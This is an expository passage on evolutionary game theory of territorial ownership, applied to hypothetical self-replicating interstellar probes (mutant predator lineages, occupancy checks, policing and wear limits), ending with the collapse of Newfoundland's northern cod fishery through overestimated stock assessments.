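Maynard Smith and Parker added a strategy called Bourgeois, which plays hawk as owner and dove as intruder. If everyone plays Bourgeois, each individual gets V as owner and nothing as intruder, which averages V/2 if it is the owner in half of its contests.

A rare mutant that always plays hawk does equally well as owner. As intruder, it meets an owner that fights back, and gets (V − C)/2. Its average is

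½ · V + ½ · (V − C)/2 = (3V − C)/4

A mutant that always plays hawk does worse than the others if (3V − C)/4 < V/2, or C > V. A mutant that always plays dove averages only V/4, because it shares the prize as owner and gets nothing as intruder. Bourgeois is therefore evolutionarily stable when injury does more harm than the prize is worth. With a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 20, Bourgeois averages 5 and the hawk 2.5. If the injury cost is only 5, the hawk averages 6.25 and spreads.

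### The rule that owners yield

The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, is also stable when C exceeds V, because swapping "owner" and "intruder" leaves the arithmetic of the proof unchanged. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, note that a rule based on any visible difference between the players would also work, such as one in which the player facing the sun retreats. Yet they knew of only two species in which owners systematically give way, a social spider and a captive fish called the goldeye.

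Maynard Smith answered that animals following the mirror-image rule would spend their lives moving. Each would take a territory, lose it to the next arrival and go to displace another owner, with no time left to breed. The objection is plausible, but it depends on what happens to the players after the contest, which the simple game leaves out.

### Intruders with nothing to lose

Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that V and C depend on how the rest of the population behaves. V is the value of winning, and C is the number of future offspring an individual gives up by fighting and losing instead of retreating. If animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time and vacancies are rare, an intruder that always retreats will probably never breed. It loses almost nothing even if the fight kills it, so C is close to zero. V is large because the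 winner can expect to keep the territory in a population that respects ownership. The condition C > V therefore fails.

Grafen called this the desperado effect. It applies even if owners are stronger, because an animal with no other prospect of breeding should fight even if its chance of winning is small. It also applies to any other rule that makes some individuals lose for the rest of their lives, such as one that favours large adults. It does not apply to a rule that favours older animals, because a young animal that avoids injury will benefit from the rule when it is older.

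The speckled wood avoids the desperado effect, in which animals with little to lose fight owners for their territory. A sunspot may disappear within two hours, new ones keep forming, and males can probably find some mates elsewhere. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) found that owners got about twice as many matings as other males, so a male without a sunspot still had something to lose. Kaiser and colleagues found that males became bolder after losing a contest and suggested a desperado effect as one explanation, but they did not test whether the bolder losers went on to win.

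Grafen also warned that counting retreats can exaggerate how much intruders respect ownership. An intruder may be looking for a vacancy, or testing several owners before it attacks the weakest. In the second case, an observer would record many peaceful retreats and one fight, although the intruder planned to fight all along.

### Counting territories and homeless rivals

Kokko and colleagues built a model in which the numbers of homeless animals and vacant territories depend on how much the animals fight. Owners produce one offspring per unit of time, and the young start out homeless. Homeless animals fill territories whose owners have died. They also inspect occupied territories and may challenge the owners, and the loser of a fight sometimes dies.

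If every inspection leads to a fight, the number of homeless animals per territory settles at

n = (1 − a)/(b + rd)

Here a and b are the death rates of owners and homeless animals from causes other than fighting, r is the number of occupied territories each homeless animal inspects per unit of time, and d is the chance that a loser dies. If intruders never fight, the term rd disappears.

In one of the team's examples, a and b are both 0.5, r is 10 and d is 0.5. Full respect for ownership leaves one homeless animal per territory, while constant fighting leaves one for every 11 territories. Each homeless animal finds a vacancy 16 times as often under constant fighting as under full respect, because it has fewer competitors and more owners die. This makes waiting better than fighting, so some intruders stop challenging owners, and the population settles at partial respect. If d is only 0.1,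 constant fighting makes vacancies four times as easy to find, and everyone continues to fight.

More fighting makes intruders more willing to wait, but it also makes owners more willing to defend their territory. Fights kill potential challengers, so the territory becomes safer to hold and more worth defending. Owners and intruders can therefore take different roles even if neither is stronger.

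Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, inspection rates and fighting risks, each time starting with a population in which everyone fought. Full or partial respect for ownership evolved in 592 cases, and constant fighting persisted in 398. The mirror-image rule, under which owners yield to intruders, evolved in only ten. In those ten, owners died from causes other than fighting at 44 times the rate of homeless animals on average. The mirror-image rule is stable whenever full respect is, but populations that start out fighting rarely evolve it.

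Adding differences in strength increased respect for ownership only slightly. In one comparison, intruders challenged owners in about 40 percent of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23 percent when the stronger animal always won. They challenged less often in the second case because 94 percent of owners were strong fighters, compared with 48 percent of homeless animals.

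The model also suggests another interpretation of the butterfly experiments. In Kemp and Wiklund's tests, contests began immediately, as would happen if intruders did not respect ownership and lost only because aggressive males had become owners. Other studies may have overlooked intruders that did respect ownership. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that excluded every encounter in which the intruder simply retreated, which was 95 percent of the total.

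### When ownership is unclear

In the basic game, both players know which of them is the owner. Probes could get this wrong after a false vacancy, or when two arrive at almost the same time. A little more algebra shows how much of this confusion the Bourgeois rule can tolerate.

Suppose that in a fraction e of contests both players take themselves for the owner, as in Davies's last test. They fight, and average (V − C)/2. In all other contests the average is still V/2, so the overall average is

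(1 − e) · V/2 + e · (V − C)/2 = V/2 − eC/2

The confusion lowers each player's payoff by eC/2. The condition for intruders to yield is still C > V, because a player that thinks it is the intruder still faces an owner that will fight.

Owners, however, now have a reason to yield. A player is the only owner in (1 − e)/2 of its contests and one of two supposed owners in a further e. Fighting brings it V in the first case and (V − C)/2 in the second, while yielding brings V/2 and nothing. Fighting is better only if

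(1 − e)/2 · V + e · (V − C)/2 > (1 − e)/2 · V/2

which simplifies to C < V(1 + e)/(2e). If a tenth of contests have two supposed owners, owners should defend themselves only if injury costs less than 5.5 times the prize.

Now suppose instead that in a fraction u of contests both players take themselves for the intruder. Both play dove, one gets the prize by chance, and the average payoff remains V/2. But a player that attacks despite taking itself for the intruder will sometimes meet no resistance. It is the real intruder in (1 − u)/2 of its contests and one of two supposed intruders in a further u. Yielding is better only if

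u · V/2 > (1 − u)/2 · (V − C)/2 + u · V

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives (1 − u)(C − V) > 2uV, and therefore

C > V(1 + u)/(1 − u)

The table shows the range of injury costs for which Bourgeois is stable, with only one kind of confusion present at a time.

| Share of contests with confusion | Both take themselves for owners | Both take themselves for intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | C between V and 50.5V | C above 1.02V |
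| 10 percent | C between V and 5.5V | C above 1.22V |
| 20 percent | C between V and 3V | C above 1.5V |
| 50 percent | C between V and 1.5V | C above 3V |

Moderate confusion is therefore tolerable unless fights are very damaging. A rule that every probe must retreat when in doubt would prevent fights within a lineage, but it would also increase u and so benefit any rival that attacks.

### What a probe would lose by leaving

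To apply the game to a star system, suppose the system is worth S to whichever probe holds it, measured in future copies or anything else the builders value. A newcomer that leaves has a chance p of settling in a free system of equal value, so leaving is worth pS. Winning a fight would bring it S − pS more than leaving, which is V. If the loser is destroyed, losing costs it pS, which is C. The condition C > V becomes

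pS > S − pS, or p > ½

A newcomer with an even chance of winning should therefore leave if its chance p of finding a free system is greater than one half. If its chance of winning is w instead, it should leave when p is greater than w.

Early in an expansion, newcomers have strong reason to respect ownership. Most stars are free, and if nine voyages in ten succeed, p is about 0.9, so a newcomer would have to be almost certain of winning to risk a fight. The danger at this stage is that owners give way too easily. With p at 0.9, C is nine times V, so if both probes believed they were the owner in a tenth of contests, an owner would do better to leave too. This applies only to owners that have not yet built much and could leave as easily as newcomers.

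The case for respecting ownership weakens sharply once a region is full. Star systems last for billions of years, a probe needs a system's material to copy itself, and vacancies become rare, so all three of Grafen's conditions hold. If p falls to 1 percent, even a 2 percent chance of winning justifies a fight. An occupancy check meant to stop growth would therefore come under the most pressure in a full region, where it is most needed.

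A probe like REPRO arrives with empty tanks, so if the owner refused to let it refuel, p would be zero and it might have nothing to lose by fighting, even if there were free stars nearby. The owner could remove this motive by supplying the fuel. Its plants already collect a full load for every probe it builds, and giving one away would delay its next launch by at most 500 years. Letting the newcomer collect its own fuel would be riskier, because the plants it would have to build could also support a permanent settlement.

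### Whether a head start protects the owner

At the growth rate of a REPRO factory, an owner that landed a century before its rival would have 3.8 times as much machinery, and one that landed 500 years earlier would have about 780 times as much. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its machinery, the newcomer would have a 21 percent chance against the first owner and about 0.13 percent against the second. The newcomer should leave the second system even if its prospects elsewhere were poor. The owner's advantage would grow with time, as it did for Krebs's great tits.

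This favours the owner only if the newcomer has to land and build before it fights. A ship travelling at 12 percent of light speed could release projectiles before it started to brake. At that speed, each kilogram has the energy of about 155,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. A factory on a moon follows a predictable orbit, and a projectile has no engine exhaust to warn the owner. The attacker would lose little by destroying the factory, because it needs the system's raw material.

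But the attacker would have to locate the factory before arriving, and a quiet factory is hard to find even from inside the system. An owner could also bury its machinery or spread it over several moons. A head start would therefore help most against a newcomer that discovers the owner only after braking, and much less against one that set out to take an occupied system.

### Whether strangers would follow the same rule

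The builders of a single lineage of probes can program newcomers to yield to owners, so this behavior doesn't have to evolve. The builders gain nothing when one of their probes takes a system from another, and they lose whatever the fight destroys.

Natural selection might produce a convention between lineages, as it does in the models of animals, but only if contests were common. A male speckled wood can meet many rivals in a day, while a probe might never meet one from another lineage. A one-in-a-million variant with a 10 percent advantage needs 138 generations to become as common as the alternative, which would take about 214,000 years with REPRO's copying cycle. If only one voyage in a hundred led to a contest with another lineage, the average advantage would be 0.1 percent, and the spread would take about 21 million years. That is five times as long as Tipler's faster estimate for crossing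 the whole Galaxy. A lineage would therefore have filled its region long before its probes evolved a convention for such contests.

Builders would therefore have to choose the rule in advance, without knowing what others had chosen. Suppose probes from one lineage followed the rule that owners keep their systems, and probes from another followed the rule that newcomers take them. If a probe from the second lineage arrived at a system owned by the first, both would fight. If the first lineage's probe were the newcomer instead, both would give way, and the system might be left empty.

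Separate builders have some reason to choose the same rule. If owners had to yield, a factory that had grown for 500 years could lose everything to the next arrival, and few factories would finish a copy if newcomers came more often than every 500 years. Any builder who worked this out would prefer to let owners keep their systems. The argument is weaker for a builder who expected to arrive last and find every system taken.

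Probes could keep respecting ownership in a full region if they placed no value on copying themselves. An animal that never breeds leaves no descendants, so natural selection favours taking risks to breed. A probe has no such reason to take risks unless its builders give it one. They could program it to study the system from a distance, or to shut down, when it found an owner. That probe would lose nothing by yielding, however few free stars were left. The desperado effect would return only if a copying error or another builder produced probes that attacked owners to keep copying themselves. Selection for fast expansion could then favour those probes.

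## Rival and mutant probe lineages in simulated galaxies

A peaceful lineage could produce a probe that attacks others to keep copying itself. Any probe that mines must be able to tell related probes from metal deposits, and a copying error could break that ability. The mutant might then dismantle a sister factory, which in REPRO's case contains 346,000 tonnes of refined material, to build its own copies. Those copies would inherit the fault. An occupancy check would not stop them, because they would classify the resident probe as raw material and judge the system to be empty.

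Chyba and Hand argued in 2005 that predatory probes would keep other self-replicating probes from spreading far, which might explain why nobody has seen one. Others have since tested the idea with equations from ecology.

### Predators that live only on other probes

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, used the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of a predator such as the fox and its prey. At each star, x is the number of ordinary probes (the prey) and y the number of mutants (the predators). In outline:

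dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy + exchange with neighbouring stars

dy/dt = δxy − γy + exchange with neighbouring stars

Forgan linked stars in the Galactic habitable zone, the part of the Galaxy best suited to life, into a network and let predator and prey probes move along the links. At each star, prey multiply at rate α until they approach K, the number that the star can support. The parameter β sets how quickly each predator destroys prey, δ sets how quickly captured prey become new predators, and γ sets how quickly predators fail.

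Without exchange, the two populations are steady when

x = γ/δ and y = (α/β)(1 − γ/(δK))

The steady number of prey depends only on how fast predators fail and replace themselves, not on how fast the prey multiply. If γ is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, two prey remain at each star. When there are fewer than two prey, predators fail faster than they replace themselves, so their number falls and the prey recover.

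In the simulations, the predator and prey populations either settled at fixed numbers or kept rising and falling, depending on the rates. Large numbers of prey could persist throughout the Galaxy, although fewer than the stars could have supported. Forgan concluded that predation is "in effect not a solution at all" to the Fermi paradox. The simulations show that prey can survive predators, but they don't show how likely this is, because the outcome is sensitive to rates that nobody knows.

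The equations also make survival too easy, because they allow fractions of a probe. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) mentions this weakness, which ecologists call the "attofox" problem. In one of its examples, both populations start at three, and the number of prey then swings between about 0.55 and 4.9. If these numbers counted individual probes around one star, the prey there would die out at the first low point. On a network, arrivals from another star could replace them, which is a better reason to expect prey to persist.

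### Predators that can also mine

Chen and colleagues objected that a mutation that broke recognition would probably leave a probe's ability to mine intact. A fox starves without rabbits, but a mutant probe could go back to digging. They therefore gave the predators a second source of growth:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

A is the rate at which predators multiply by mining, and B is the small rate at which mutation turns prey into predators. The model treats all probes as one population, with no stars or travel. The main example uses α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01.

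In this version the original probes die out. Prey decline whenever y is greater than (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 with these numbers. Because A is greater than γ, the predators multiply even when they catch nothing, so y passes that level and stays above it. The result is the same if B is zero and the mutation happens only once.

Predation hardly reduces the total number of probes. Once the prey are gone, the predators grow at a rate of A − γ, or 0.75, compared with 1 for a lineage that never mutated. Chen and colleagues therefore agree with Forgan that predation would leave the Galaxy full of probes, but they expect the mutants to replace the original lineage.

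The prey die out only if the predators become numerous enough. If the predators' own limits held them to P per star, the prey would survive wherever P was less than (α − B)/β. A mutant that could no longer recognise relatives but still obeyed a strict population cap might therefore leave some prey alive, while one that had also lost the cap would not.

Chen and colleagues advise against building in a "kill code" that stops a probe from gathering material once it has mutated too far to recognise its relatives. Linking recognition to gathering might raise the chance that one error changes both and produces a predator that feeds only on the original probes. Such predators would hold the population in cycles or at a fixed level. In one example with short-lived predators of this kind, the numbers settle at 2.5 prey and 0.5 predators.

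Their advice suits a builder who wants the probes to keep multiplying. For a builder who wants to limit their numbers, a specialised predator that held the population down would be less harmful than a general one that replaced the lineage. The argument also conflicts with the idea of building a density check into a part the probe needs for copying. Chen and colleagues support their position with an analogy to viruses, whose virulence can change along with their ability to spread, but do not calculate the probability of a double fault.

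### Whether predators can catch the front

Neither model includes an expanding front. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argued that this omission matters because a predator has to reach its prey. Probes at the front always move outward at full speed, and one probe can hardly catch another between the stars. A predator that appears behind the front has to stop and copy itself just as its prey do, so at equal speed it never catches up with them.

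*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) applies the same geometry to waves of probes spreading between galaxies. A new wave that starts inside an old one cannot outrun it if both travel at the same speed without pausing. The conclusion depends on both conditions, which predators might not meet.

A REPRO takes 50 years to fly six light-years, 500 to grow its factory and 500 to build its first daughter, so the front advances six light-years every 1,050 years. If a predator could take over a finished factory and skip the growth stage, each step would take 550 years, and the predator would advance nearly twice as fast as the front. Starting 100 light-years behind, it would catch up after about 19,000 years. It would then have to slow down, because the newest factories would still be growing when it reached them.

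Wiley argued that predators that pause for less time could overtake the prey in only one direction. That is true of a single pursuing group, but predators that spread in every direction could eventually catch the whole front if they had enough room. With the REPRO figures and a home star at the centre of the Galaxy, a mutant lineage would catch even the opposite side of the front before it reached the rim, but only if the lineage arose within about 16,000 light-years of home.

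Even slow predators would have time to destroy the original lineage later. Once the prey reached the edge of the Galaxy, they would have nowhere left to go, and predators advancing at the same pace would need at most about 18 million years to cross to the far side. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually win. The front argument therefore gives more reason to think the original lineage would explore the Galaxy than to think it would survive.

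If predators stay where there is prey, they may also block healthy probes from the region beyond them, leaving a gap that Wiley calls a "predator shadow". Enough separate mutations around the home star could surround the whole lineage with predators. But predators that can mine would settle the shadow themselves.

| Model | What predators live on | How it treats space | What happens to the original lineage |
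|---|---|---|---|
| Forgan | Other probes | A network of linked stars | Survives in reduced numbers |
| Chen and colleagues | Other probes and raw material | One mixed population | Dies out; predators replace it |
| Wiley | Other probes | An expanding disc | Outruns predators until it reaches an edge |

All three assume that the mutation occurs. Wiley doubts it would happen often. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copying events, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison understates the risk for probes if one error is enough to break recognition, since most cancers need several mutations in the same line of cells.

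### Errors that wear a lineage out

Copying errors could also end a lineage without producing any predators. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considered errors in the machines that make the parts rather than in the stored instructions. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe. Over many generations, these faults may build up until the factory can no longer make a working probe, even if its software is still correct. This outcome is known as an error catastrophe.

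In Kowald's illustration, a probe keeps a fraction q of its parent's ability to function, so after n generations its ability is

S(n) = qⁿ

and the time it needs to copy itself is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the level at which copying stops, and k sets the overall pace. Kowald assumed a loss of 5 percent per copy (q = 0.95), set S_d at 0.1, and chose k so that the first copy takes 500 years. With these values, copying stops after 45 generations. If stars are five light-years apart and ships travel at 1 percent of light speed, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light-years.

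The collapse follows from assuming that q is always less than 1. Kowald acknowledges that living cells avoid this collapse, because above a certain accuracy their errors level off instead of accumulating. The argument for the assumption is that greater accuracy needs more checks and machinery, which slows copying. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most would care little about results from distant stars, so they would choose a probe that copies quickly but wears out.

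This requires every builder to make the same choice, and the improvement needed may be small. A lineage needs 20,000 generations to cross 100,000 light-years in steps of five light-years, so by Kowald's formula it would have to keep the loss below about 0.0115 percent per copy. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery replies that precise measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality. For example, a factory could check its tools against a known wavelength of light instead of its parent's tools.

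Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examined whether self-replicating probes must fail after some number of generations. The paper considered growth rates, propulsion, the size of the industry that each probe starts with, and the motives of builders and machines, and concluded that probes may spread freely through the Galaxy if the initial conditions are favourable. Their absence from the Solar System would still allow one or a very few industrial civilizations in the Galaxy.

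A builder could use wear as a limit. A lineage confined to a range of 225 light-years could reach only roughly 140,000 star systems, so it could not fill the Galaxy. But wear would also damage the other limits. In one example lineage, each probe makes two launches, nine in ten launches survive, and the sensors at first detect 90 percent of occupants. If the sensors lost 5 percent of their ability with each copy, the occupancy check would become too poor to prevent runaway growth at the 14th generation. The probes could keep copying themselves, ever more slowly, for about 30 more generations.

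### Selection at the frontier

Rival lineages can affect each other without fighting, by taking free systems first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models such a race among colonists that send out "seeds", which could be self-replicating probes. A seed lands at a star, uses local resources to grow, and launches more seeds. Colonies can differ in how long they grow, how many seeds they launch, and how fast and how well protected those seeds are. Nobody enforces property rights over empty systems, so each goes to whoever lands first, and nobody has to spend resources defending one.

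The number of successful offspring from each colony at the very front, where every system is free, is

G = R/(C · A)

R is the resources available for launches, C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight. If a flight covers a distance x, and T is the time from one landing to the next, the front advances at speed x/T.

A lineage with G above 1 could launch a little sooner or send its seeds a little farther, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Other lineages would do the same until G is exactly 1 and x/T is as large as possible. At that point, one seed per colony survives on average, however many the colony launches. Colonies grow while the gain from growing exceeds the loss from waiting, and then put nearly all their resources into launches.

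Selection also favours tougher seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it changes A, the fraction of seeds that survive a flight, to its square root. If one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive, one in a million would survive at half the risk, so the tougher seed is worth making even if it takes up to a million times the resources.

Hanson derives all this from the assumptions that colonies vary, that they choose for themselves, and that the race has lasted long enough for the fastest to dominate. The model does not show how long that takes. It also leaves out changes in technology, slower waves of settlers with other preferences, and cooperation between colonies.

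### What happens to a lineage that obeys limits

Skipping claimed systems would barely slow a lineage at the front, where almost every system is unclaimed. Searching each system first to make sure it is unclaimed would slow the lineage more. If each probe searched for a century before it began to build, a REPRO lineage would take 1,150 years per step instead of 1,050. By the time a lineage that didn't search had advanced 1,000 light-years, the one that did would be 87 light-years behind.

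A mutant that skipped the search would still need a long time to displace its relatives, because it would have to spread sideways along the front as well as outward. In a flat disc, if the mutants' front is ρ times as fast, and the mutation happens at a distance r₀ from home, the mutants' share of the front when it reaches a distance r is

√(ρ² − 1) · ln(r/r₀)/π

until it reaches 1. Here ρ is 1,150/1,050, or about 1.095. A mutation 1,000 light-years from home would give the mutants 56 percent of the front at 50,000 light-years, and one at 10,000 light-years would give them 23 percent. A modest handicap could therefore leave the restrained lineage with a large part of the Galaxy, unless the mutation happened early or many times.

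Selection would not remove every kind of occupancy check. In Hanson's model, a seed that lands at an occupied star is too weak to try another, so checking in advance is in its own interest. If a fraction P of systems is taken and ε measures the error in the check, the chance Q of landing at a free one is given by

(1 − Q)/Q = εP/(1 − P)

If a check always recognises a free system but misses one occupant in ten, ε is 0.1. A seed using this check has a 91 percent chance of finding a free system when half are taken, and 9 percent when 99 percent are taken. Hanson concludes that seeds would devote more resources to checking as free systems became scarce. This holds only while owners keep their systems, because a predator that could dismantle the owner would have no reason to avoid occupied systems.

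A resource quota slows a lineage only if it prevents useful launches. Ellery argues that a star system contains far more than a probe needs, so local supplies would hardly affect how fast probes spread. A quota would matter more in a race at Hanson's limit. If only one seed in 500 survives the usual flight and the risk per light-year is constant, a colony limited to 400 seeds would have to shorten its flights by about 4 percent to keep replacing itself, and one limited to 40 seeds would have to shorten them by about 41 percent.

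### Restraint behind the front and the advantage of arriving first

The pressure to hurry is greatest at the frontier, so a lineage could expand freely there and apply its quotas only in systems it had already settled. Wiley recounts a similar proposal by McInnes, in which a civilization allows exponential growth at the frontier and levels off behind it. Such a civilization could fill the Galaxy in a few million years. These quotas would protect material but would not limit the number of systems the lineage enters.

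On a mailing list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long but said somebody would have to work out a model. Another correspondent suggested that the pioneers' mutant descendants would settle behind them as "squatters". Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it either.

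A restrained lineage could also try to fill the region before anyone else. Sandberg (2018) found in *Space races* that when two groups from one species start together and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources can take everything, because it can send a faster probe to every target. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system, since the owner could destroy its resources rather than lose them. A probe that uses one percent of a moon could hardly threaten to destroy the resources in the rest of its system. It would be guarding much unused material against newcomers with little to lose, and yielding to owners is least stable under those conditions.

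Sandberg points out that longer flights give selection fewer generations to act. A lineage that travels six light-years per flight needs more than 8,000 generations to get from the centre of the Galaxy to the rim. With flights of 1,000 light-years it needs 50, too few for a one-in-a-million variant with a 10 percent advantage to become common. A builder who fears selection at the frontier should therefore prefer a few long flights to many short ones, even if more probes are lost on the way.

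### Probes that police other probes

John Gertz has suggested that a network of established probes could enforce limits on others. Sagan and Newman had already imagined machines that hunt self-replicating probes. Kipping cites Forgan's predator model as evidence against this idea, since predators in the model rarely reduce the population by much.

That evidence applies to hunters that live on what they catch. In the single-star equations, they would stop multiplying when γ/δ offenders were left, so some offenders would always remain. A police force that kept a constant number P at each star, whether or not it caught anything, would eliminate offenders if βP were greater than α. It would need its own supply of material. It would also need a reliable cap on its numbers, because police that could mine and multiply without one would be the predators in the model by Chen and colleagues.

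In a settled region, police would have time to act. A REPRO that lands where it should not needs 1,000 years to grow a factory and build its first copy. If a neighbour D light-years away sees the landing and immediately launches a ship at 12 percent of light speed, the ship arrives about 9.3D years after the landing. Any neighbour within 107 light-years could therefore arrive before the first illicit copy leaves, if it has a fuelled ship ready and can detect the landing at that distance.

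At the frontier, any enforcers would be behind the colonists they were trying to catch. When Wei Dai raised the idea of enforcement, Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because the frontier was already moving at the fastest sustainable speed. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Those colonists would have to keep up with the frontier and still have resources left for policing, but a lineage expanding at Hanson's fastest sustainable speed has none left.

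Police also have to recognise offenders. A probe with a broken population cap may carry a valid family signature, so the police would have to count its launches or inspect its program. If one probe in a million was an offender, and the inspection wrongly flagged one compliant probe in 10,000, the police would destroy about 100 compliant probes for each offender. Requiring a second, independent inspection with the same error rate to flag the probe as well would reduce this to about one compliant probe for every 100 offenders.

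*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes replication that others can audit, with the launching civilization keeping the authority to shut down any probe. A shutdown order travels at the speed of light and takes fewer resources than an armed ship, but it works only on a probe that still responds to commands. Armed police ships can act against unresponsive probes, but they have to carry the same kind of recognition program whose failure produces predators. A copying error in that program would make the ships attack the probes they were built to protect.

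Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants treat a new frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. For probes, that era would probably end soon after the first launches. While all the factories are within about 100 light-years of one another, any of them can reach an offender in time. Later, most of the lineage will be too far from the expansion front to do so.

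## Catch quotas based on wrong estimates: the collapse of northern cod

A lineage with no rivals or mutants can still overuse a star system if it bases its quota on a wrong estimate of what the system contains. Canada made this mistake with northern cod, the stock of Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. From 1977 its fishery managers aimed to take a modest share of the fish each year, but in July 1992 the government closed the fishery because so few fish were left.

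*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, reports that boats caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year in the century before 1950. Catches reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers took most of the fish, and fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. Quotas began in 1973 but were at first too high to limit the catch. The 1974 quota was 657,000 tonnes, but the fleets could catch only about 372,000.

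### The target after 1977

In January 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, which brought nearly all of the stock under its control. Managers expressed their target as a fishing mortality, F, the rate at which boats remove fish. If fish die of other causes at a rate M, the share of the stock that boats take in a year is

share = F/(F + M) · (1 − e^(−(F + M)))

*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) is the account by the government scientists who assessed the stock. In the mid-1970s fishing mortality (F) had approached 1.0, which removes about 58 percent of the fish each year if natural mortality (M) is 0.2. The new target was 0.16 until 1983, to let the stock rebuild, and 0.2 from 1984, which removes about 16 percent a year.

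Fisheries scientists call the second target F0.1. Each additional increase in fishing adds less to the catch that a given number of young fish will eventually provide. F0.1 is the fishing rate at which a small increase adds a tenth as much catch as the same increase would add starting from no fishing. This rate is lower than the one that gives the largest catch, so the rule itself was fairly cautious.

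### How the assessors counted the fish

Nobody can count cod directly, so the assessors worked backwards from the catch. Take all the cod born in one year. Let N be the number alive at the start of a later year, C the number that boats catch during that year, and N′ the number alive at the end. If boats take the catch around the middle of the year, then approximately

N = N′ · e^M + C · e^(M/2)

Repeating this calculation for earlier years gives the history of the whole age group, but it has to start from the number of fish alive now, which past catches cannot provide. Suppose M is 0.2, boats have caught 200,000 fish from the group every year, and 500,000 are still alive. An assessor who thinks a million are alive overestimates the group by a factor of 2 today, 1.7 a year ago and 1.5 three years ago. Estimates of past stocks therefore improve with time, but a quota depends on the present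 stock, which is the least certain.

The assessors estimated the present stock from two indexes, an annual trawl survey of the area by research vessels and the commercial catch rate, which is the amount of fish that trawlers caught for a given fishing effort. The survey always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rate did. The assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two, although, as Baird and colleagues admit, they had no justification for any particular weighting. For example, if the survey correctly indicated 800,000 tonnes and the catch rate indicated 1.6 million, the midpoint of 1.2 million would be 50 percent too high.

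### Why catch rates stayed high

Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues later attributed part of the increase to a more efficient fleet. Trawler crews also look for dense groups of fish, so their catch rate mostly measures how many fish are in the best places.

*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* sorted research trawls by the weight of cod they caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76 to 97 percent, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22 to 2 percent. The share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992, then fell to zero. A crew that could find the densest patches would have noticed little change in its catches until those patches disappeared.

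Fisheries scientists call this pattern hyperstability, and describe it with the equation

catch rate = q · B^β

B is the size of the stock, q is a constant, and β is less than 1 if fish stay concentrated as they become scarce. If β is 0.5, catch rates fall by only half when the stock falls to a quarter of its original size. An assessor who assumed β was 1 would think half the stock was left.

Researchers disagree about how much the use of commercial catch rates contributed to the collapse. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, recalculated the stock size from survey data alone. Catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. One of the worst errors came from the survey itself.

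### A survey that overcounted every age group

In 1987 the assessors estimated that there were about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over. At the target fishing rate, boats could have caught about 290,000 tonnes in 1988. The estimate relied heavily on the 1986 survey, which had found far more cod than the 1984 and 1985 surveys. The stock could not have grown that quickly, but the assessors had reasons to think the earlier surveys had counted too few. The water near the bottom had been unusually cold in those two years, and the surveys had also found fewer of some flatfish that boats hardly caught.

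By early 1989, new survey data and a less subjective method had convinced the assessors that the 1986 survey was wrong. The 1990 assessment put the 1986 stock at about 60 percent of the 1987 estimate. A quota set at 16 percent of an estimate that high takes about 27 percent of the real stock.

The 1986 survey had overcounted cod of every age, so averaging over ages could not remove the error. Averaging the counts of ten age groups, each wrong by about 30 percent, reduces the error to about 10 percent if the errors are independent. But when a single cause, such as fish gathering where the vessels trawl, makes all ten counts about 30 percent too high, their average is also about 30 percent too high.

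### Quotas that followed the advice too slowly

The 1989 assessment implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota, but the fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes to limit job losses and keep the stock at about its current size. The 1990 advice in the table comes from Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019), and the other figures come from Emery and from Baird and colleagues.

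| Year | Catch at the target rate (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | About 290,000, later judged far too high | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| 1989 | 125,000 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
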